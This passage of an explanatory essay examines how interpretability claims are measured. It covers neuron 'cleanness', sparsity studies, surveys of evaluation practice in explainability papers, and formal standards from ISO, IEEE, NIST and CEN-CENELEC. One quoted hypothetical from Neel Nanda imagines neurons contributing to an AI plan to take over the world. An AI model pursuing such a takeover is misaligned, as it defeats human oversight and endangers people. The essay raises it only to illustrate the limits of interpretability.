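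| A short description captures over half the variance | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% |
| A person can quickly find a clear hypothesis | Anthropic's models, without and with SoLU | 35% and 60% |
| One main meaning, judged with the help of modern AI tools | GPT-2 XL, sample of 500 | about 70% |
| One main job per pole, related offshoots allowed | Qwen3-32B | roughly 90% |

### What counts as one job

Some of those 68 points must come from better tools and some from a more lenient criterion. If a neuron has two or three meanings, Cammarata counts them as one job because he thinks the network treats them as similar. One of his example neurons first detected "iy", then also "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He counts this as one job with offshoots. Someone who requires all of a neuron's inputs to share a property would count at least two jobs.

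Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects to this. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

An auditor can also attribute too many functions to a neuron, which supports Cammarata's position. He describes a neuron that responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in both. An auditor who could read neither would have reported three unrelated functions.

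But a clever auditor can find something in common between almost any texts, so the 90% needs a null baseline. Researchers could mix the texts that activate two different neurons, present them as one neuron's, and count how often the auditor finds a single main job. If that happened for 60% of the mixtures, a score of 90% on real neurons would be much less impressive. The companion technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), does compare neurons with random directions, and it tests its descriptions by using them to simulate neurons' activity. Running such a simulation on GPT-2 XL with the 2023 cut-off would show how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% remains under the stricter criterion.

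Researchers who agreed on a formal definition could still disagree about whether a neuron has a single meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of K groups, with one concept per group, so a neuron with a single meaning has K = 1. To find K, a researcher has to decide how different two texts must be to belong to different groups. For the "do it yourself" neuron, K could reasonably be 1, 2 or 3.

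高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports an experiment that raises the same question of breadth. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. If superposition were right, the ten neurons should have become jumbles. Instead, each remained interpretable but responded to a broader range of features, and one detected curves at angles that had previously required ten separate detectors. This is some evidence against arbitrary packing, at least in that layer. It also means that detecting "curves and rings" counts as one function in the small layer but ten in the large one.

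The count changes again if researchers look at a neuron's effect on the output instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure is a share of cases, not of neurons or poles, so it is not comparable with Cammarata's 90%.

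### Clean by share or by number

"Clean" can also mean that a model needs only a few of its neurons at a time. Earlier work supports this part of the claim. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. This part is also easier to measure, because researchers don't have to decide what counts as a job.

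Tigges and colleagues kept the most active neurons for each token, set the rest to zero and measured how much the model's loss rose. In one Qwen model, which routes each token to a few specialised sub-networks, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks (about 7.8%) raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then tested 23 open models using the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

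Larger Gemma models are therefore cleaner when measured by the share of neurons they need, but less clean when measured by the number. The number matters more to someone tracing a single prediction by hand, who has to explain each neuron on the list. The share is more relevant for comparing how selectively different models use their neurons. Both results also depend on replacing the other neurons with zeros, which is one of several possible ablations.

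According to 高, Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, asked whether cleanness could become a formal metric, and Cammarata replied that this would not be hard. Computing a number is fairly easy, but the essay's critics and supporters would choose different numbers.

Even a universally accepted metric would measure only part of what people mean by understanding a model. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. The same article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible if identifying what a neuron does is only a small part of explaining a computation. Nanda's other worry is similar. In his example, reported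 by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

### What researchers do by default

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people, which suggests that researchers have not agreed on such tests as a standard procedure. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade and found that 253 mentioned human evaluation. Only 126, or 0.7% of the total, supported a claim of human explainability with tests on people. Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a Croatian news report on the review, adds that the researchers had expected 30% to 40%.

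This share may be slightly too low because the denominator includes all 18,254 papers, and a paper that never claims people will understand its explanations does not need to test them on people. But if only half of the papers made such a claim, the share would still be 1.4%.

*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher share of papers with user studies, 11%, in a narrower sample. The researchers had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The estimate is rough, because they checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. An error rate of 12% on the question about user studies could easily distort a share as small as 11%. Still, tests with people were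 rare in both reviews.

Faithfulness tests are closer to a norm, with 56% of the papers claiming to perform one. But researchers may use that name for different tests, as in the seven circuit studies, which each made a different set of choices. Moshkovitz and colleagues also found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve.

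The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, allowing them to choose several answers. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks, 12 had used quantitative metrics and four had run user studies. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. Only three mentioned complying with regulations as a goal, so few probably felt outside pressure to use a common test.

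### Shared toolkits and proposed protocols

Researchers have gone further in sharing code. Quantus, an open-source toolkit, implements more than 30 metrics for feature attributions, grouped into categories such as faithfulness, robustness, complexity and randomisation. Two teams that use it can be sure they computed a metric in the same way. But users choose the metric and its settings, including the value that replaces a removed pixel, so two papers can both report faithfulness scores from Quantus that aren't comparable. MIB standardises the prompts and replacements as well as the code.

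Some researchers want a protocol for their own field. *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, presented at ICML 2026, criticises biologists and computer scientists who apply a single method to a model of the genome and report isolated successes. In a benchmark on transcription factors, the proteins that attach to DNA and regulate genes, different methods often gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction. The explanations also missed known regulatory patterns and did not faithfully reflect how the model reached its predictions.

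The paper proposes a tiered framework modelled on clinical trials, which require rigorous design and reporting of adverse events as well as benefits. Suppose a team explains a model's predictions for 50 DNA sequences, and the explanation highlights the known pattern in six. At present the team could publish only those six, but under a rule like the one for trials, it would have to report the other 44 too.

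Genomics is a good place to try this because biologists already know many of the patterns from laboratory work. But as with synthetic images, the model may not use a pattern that matters in the cell. The framework allows for this by treating faithfulness and biological validity as separate requirements, so a standard based on it would need to score them separately.

In November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues proposed a broader framework in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey by researchers from universities, companies and non-profits. The framework assesses claims about a model's mechanisms on five dimensions and combines them into a single protocol. The range of institutions behind the survey gives the framework a better chance of adoption than most. But it is still a proposal, and the survey lists evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems and describes the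 field's standards as still evolving.

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, doubt that any single formula for evaluating explanations could work. They point out that studies of the same kind of explanation often contradict one another, partly because their settings differ, and that realistic tests can give very different results from simplified ones. They propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately, mostly with computational tests for the algorithm that generates an explanation and user studies for the way it is presented. Researchers would then test the complete system in the setting where people will use it.

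Testing each part separately would let researchers build a library of tested parts instead of repeating every test for every product. This works only if a result for one part still holds when the other parts change. A bar chart that people read correctly when it shows five features may confuse them when it shows 50, so the library would have to record the conditions of each test.

### What the formal documents contain

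ISO and the IEC, the main international bodies for technical standards, published ISO/IEC TS 6254 in 2025. It describes objectives for explainability and approaches that organisations can use to meet them, for different stakeholders and at different stages of a system's life. ISO uses a technical specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or when agreement on a full international standard is not yet possible, so its use here suggests that consensus is incomplete.

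The IEEE, an association of engineers, published IEEE 2894 in 2024. It sets out an architecture for explainable AI, with categories of methods, situations that call for them and ways of evaluating their performance. It is a guide, which in the IEEE's terminology means that it suggests options and does not set requirements as a standard would, so developers cannot fail to comply with it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its four principles of explainable AI in 2021 as an interagency report, IR 8312. First, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Second, the people who receive an explanation should be able to understand it. Third, the explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced the output. Fourth, the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident. NIST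 calls the third principle "explanation accuracy" and distinguishes it from the accuracy of the system's decisions. NIST noted that established metrics existed for decision accuracy, but researchers were still developing them for explanation accuracy.

European standards could have more legal force. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the EU has formally listed a standard, a company that follows it can be legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. The European Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including transparency, human oversight and the accuracy of AI systems, but the accuracy of explanations is not a separate subject. The committee's draft on transparency also covers logging and human oversight.

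| Document | Kind | Closest it comes to a test of explanations | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | Technical specification | Describes approaches and what they suit | None |
| IEEE 2894 (2024) | Guide | Discusses performance evaluation | None |
| NIST IR 8312 (2021) | Report | States that an explanation should be accurate | None |
| CEN-CENELEC transparency work | Draft standard | Supports the AI Act's duty to make output interpretable | No agreed one for explanations |

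These documents do help with vocabulary. NIST's explanation accuracy is close to what researchers call faithfulness, and NIST has a separate principle for whether people understand an explanation, which makes the two ideas hard to confuse. ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary from ISO and the IEC, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. "It refuses people from the North" would not meet this definition for the invented lender's model, because the district is not a factor behind its results. But neither the definition nor NIST's principles prescribe a procedure that an auditor could use to check this.

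### Standardise now or wait?

The first argument for acting now is comparability. Readers told that 2% of neurons were readable in 2023 and 90% are readable in 2026 would infer progress, but nobody can currently say how much of it is real. If researchers had agreed to keep reporting the 2023 measure alongside any new one, readers could tell.

A standard might also change what practitioners do. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of the 34 participants chose a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten cited rigorous research. If ease matters that much, a well-documented default test with free code could improve practice even if no law required it. Results would be easier to reproduce because a second team would know which settings to use, and an auditor could hold a developer to a test the developer had not chosen.

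However, an early standard can preserve a bad measure. The 2023 neuron test is an example, although no committee adopted it. Shone and Dunlap say researchers moved away from studying neurons partly because automated descriptions fit them poorly. If Cammarata is even partly right, the low score reflected weak tools as well as the neurons themselves. An official pass mark based on that test might have discouraged the work that he and others did later. A pass mark is also subject to Goodhart's law, because developers would tune their methods to it.

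The history of the neuron test therefore supports both sides. Continuing to report the old measure would have been useful, but defining a readable neuron by it would have been harmful.

Moshkovitz and colleagues make a more fundamental argument for waiting. They think the field developed methods before deciding what explanations are for, and should now prioritise definitions, required properties, evaluation and use in real work. They do not want work on methods to stop, and they exempt research on model internals that aims only at scientific understanding.

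They argue that explainability research has no clear signal of progress, so more methods would probably add to the confusion. They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning researchers could converge on what worked because they could check whether a new image classifier made fewer mistakes on shared test images.

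This is persuasive for explanations in general, but less so for some particular tasks. Researchers can count how often an agent finds a planted behaviour, or measure how well a probe detects harmful requests. These measures are imperfect, but clear enough for Google DeepMind to have changed its research priorities. Foundations may also come partly from attempts to standardise. Miller and colleagues, for example, compared tests that were all supposed to measure the same thing and found that the choice of ablation helps define the task.

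Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss another objection, that many existing methods may be too flawed to build foundations on. They answer that foundations can be goals and tests that future methods would have to meet, and need not consist of theorems about existing ones. On this view, an evaluation standard is part of the foundations if it starts from the purpose of an explanation rather than from an available metric. Their paper includes a checklist for authors, which is itself a modest standard.

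How strong the case for waiting is therefore depends on what a committee would standardise. A rule requiring every paper to state its purpose, unit of analysis and cut-off would still apply if the metric changed, but a definition of a readable neuron would be much more likely to become outdated. Within seven weeks of Cammarata's essay, other researchers had published one test based on what a neuron adds to the output and another based on how many neurons a model needs. By comparison, ISO normally reviews a technical specification only after three years.
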